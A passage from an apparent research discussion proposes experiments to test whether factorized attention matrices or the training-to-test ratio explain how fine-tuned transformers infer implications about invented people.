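The last row distinguishes the two explanations. If only the number of examples mattered, 16 training subjects would produce a stronger inference than four, whatever the number of test subjects. The nuclear norm predicts the same lead for 16 training and 64 test subjects as for four and 16. A fair comparison would also need a control for the extra statements about test subjects, such as the same number of statements about people outside the five pairs.

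Existing results can't settle this. The experiment with invented names used a ratio of one to four and the one with PopQA names used a ratio of one to one, but the two also differed in many other ways and reported ranks instead of margins. If the rule failed, that would also be hard to interpret, because training a third factor or using Adam might remove the dependence on the ratio without removing the preference for shared patterns.

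A more direct test would be to train a deeper transformer from scratch with its output and value matrices merged. If factorization in attention is the cause, the model should lose some of its ability to infer implications. But merging would also make the model more expressive. With a hidden size of 768 and heads with an inner dimension of 64, each merged matrix has 589,824 weights, six times as many as the two factors it replaces, and its rank can be 12 times as high. Researchers would have to give the factorized model a larger inner dimension to make the two equally expressive. They would also have to keep the token vectors fixed during training, and even then the MLPs might supply the missing factorization.

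A simpler experiment could distinguish a direct link from a learned second step. After fine-tuning the model on the invented people, researchers could give it a new name in the prompt, state that this person was born in Brazil, and ask what language the person codes in. The model should favour Assembly if it has learned the step from Brazil to Assembly, but should show no particular preference for it if fine-tuning has only added Assembly to the representations of the people in its data.
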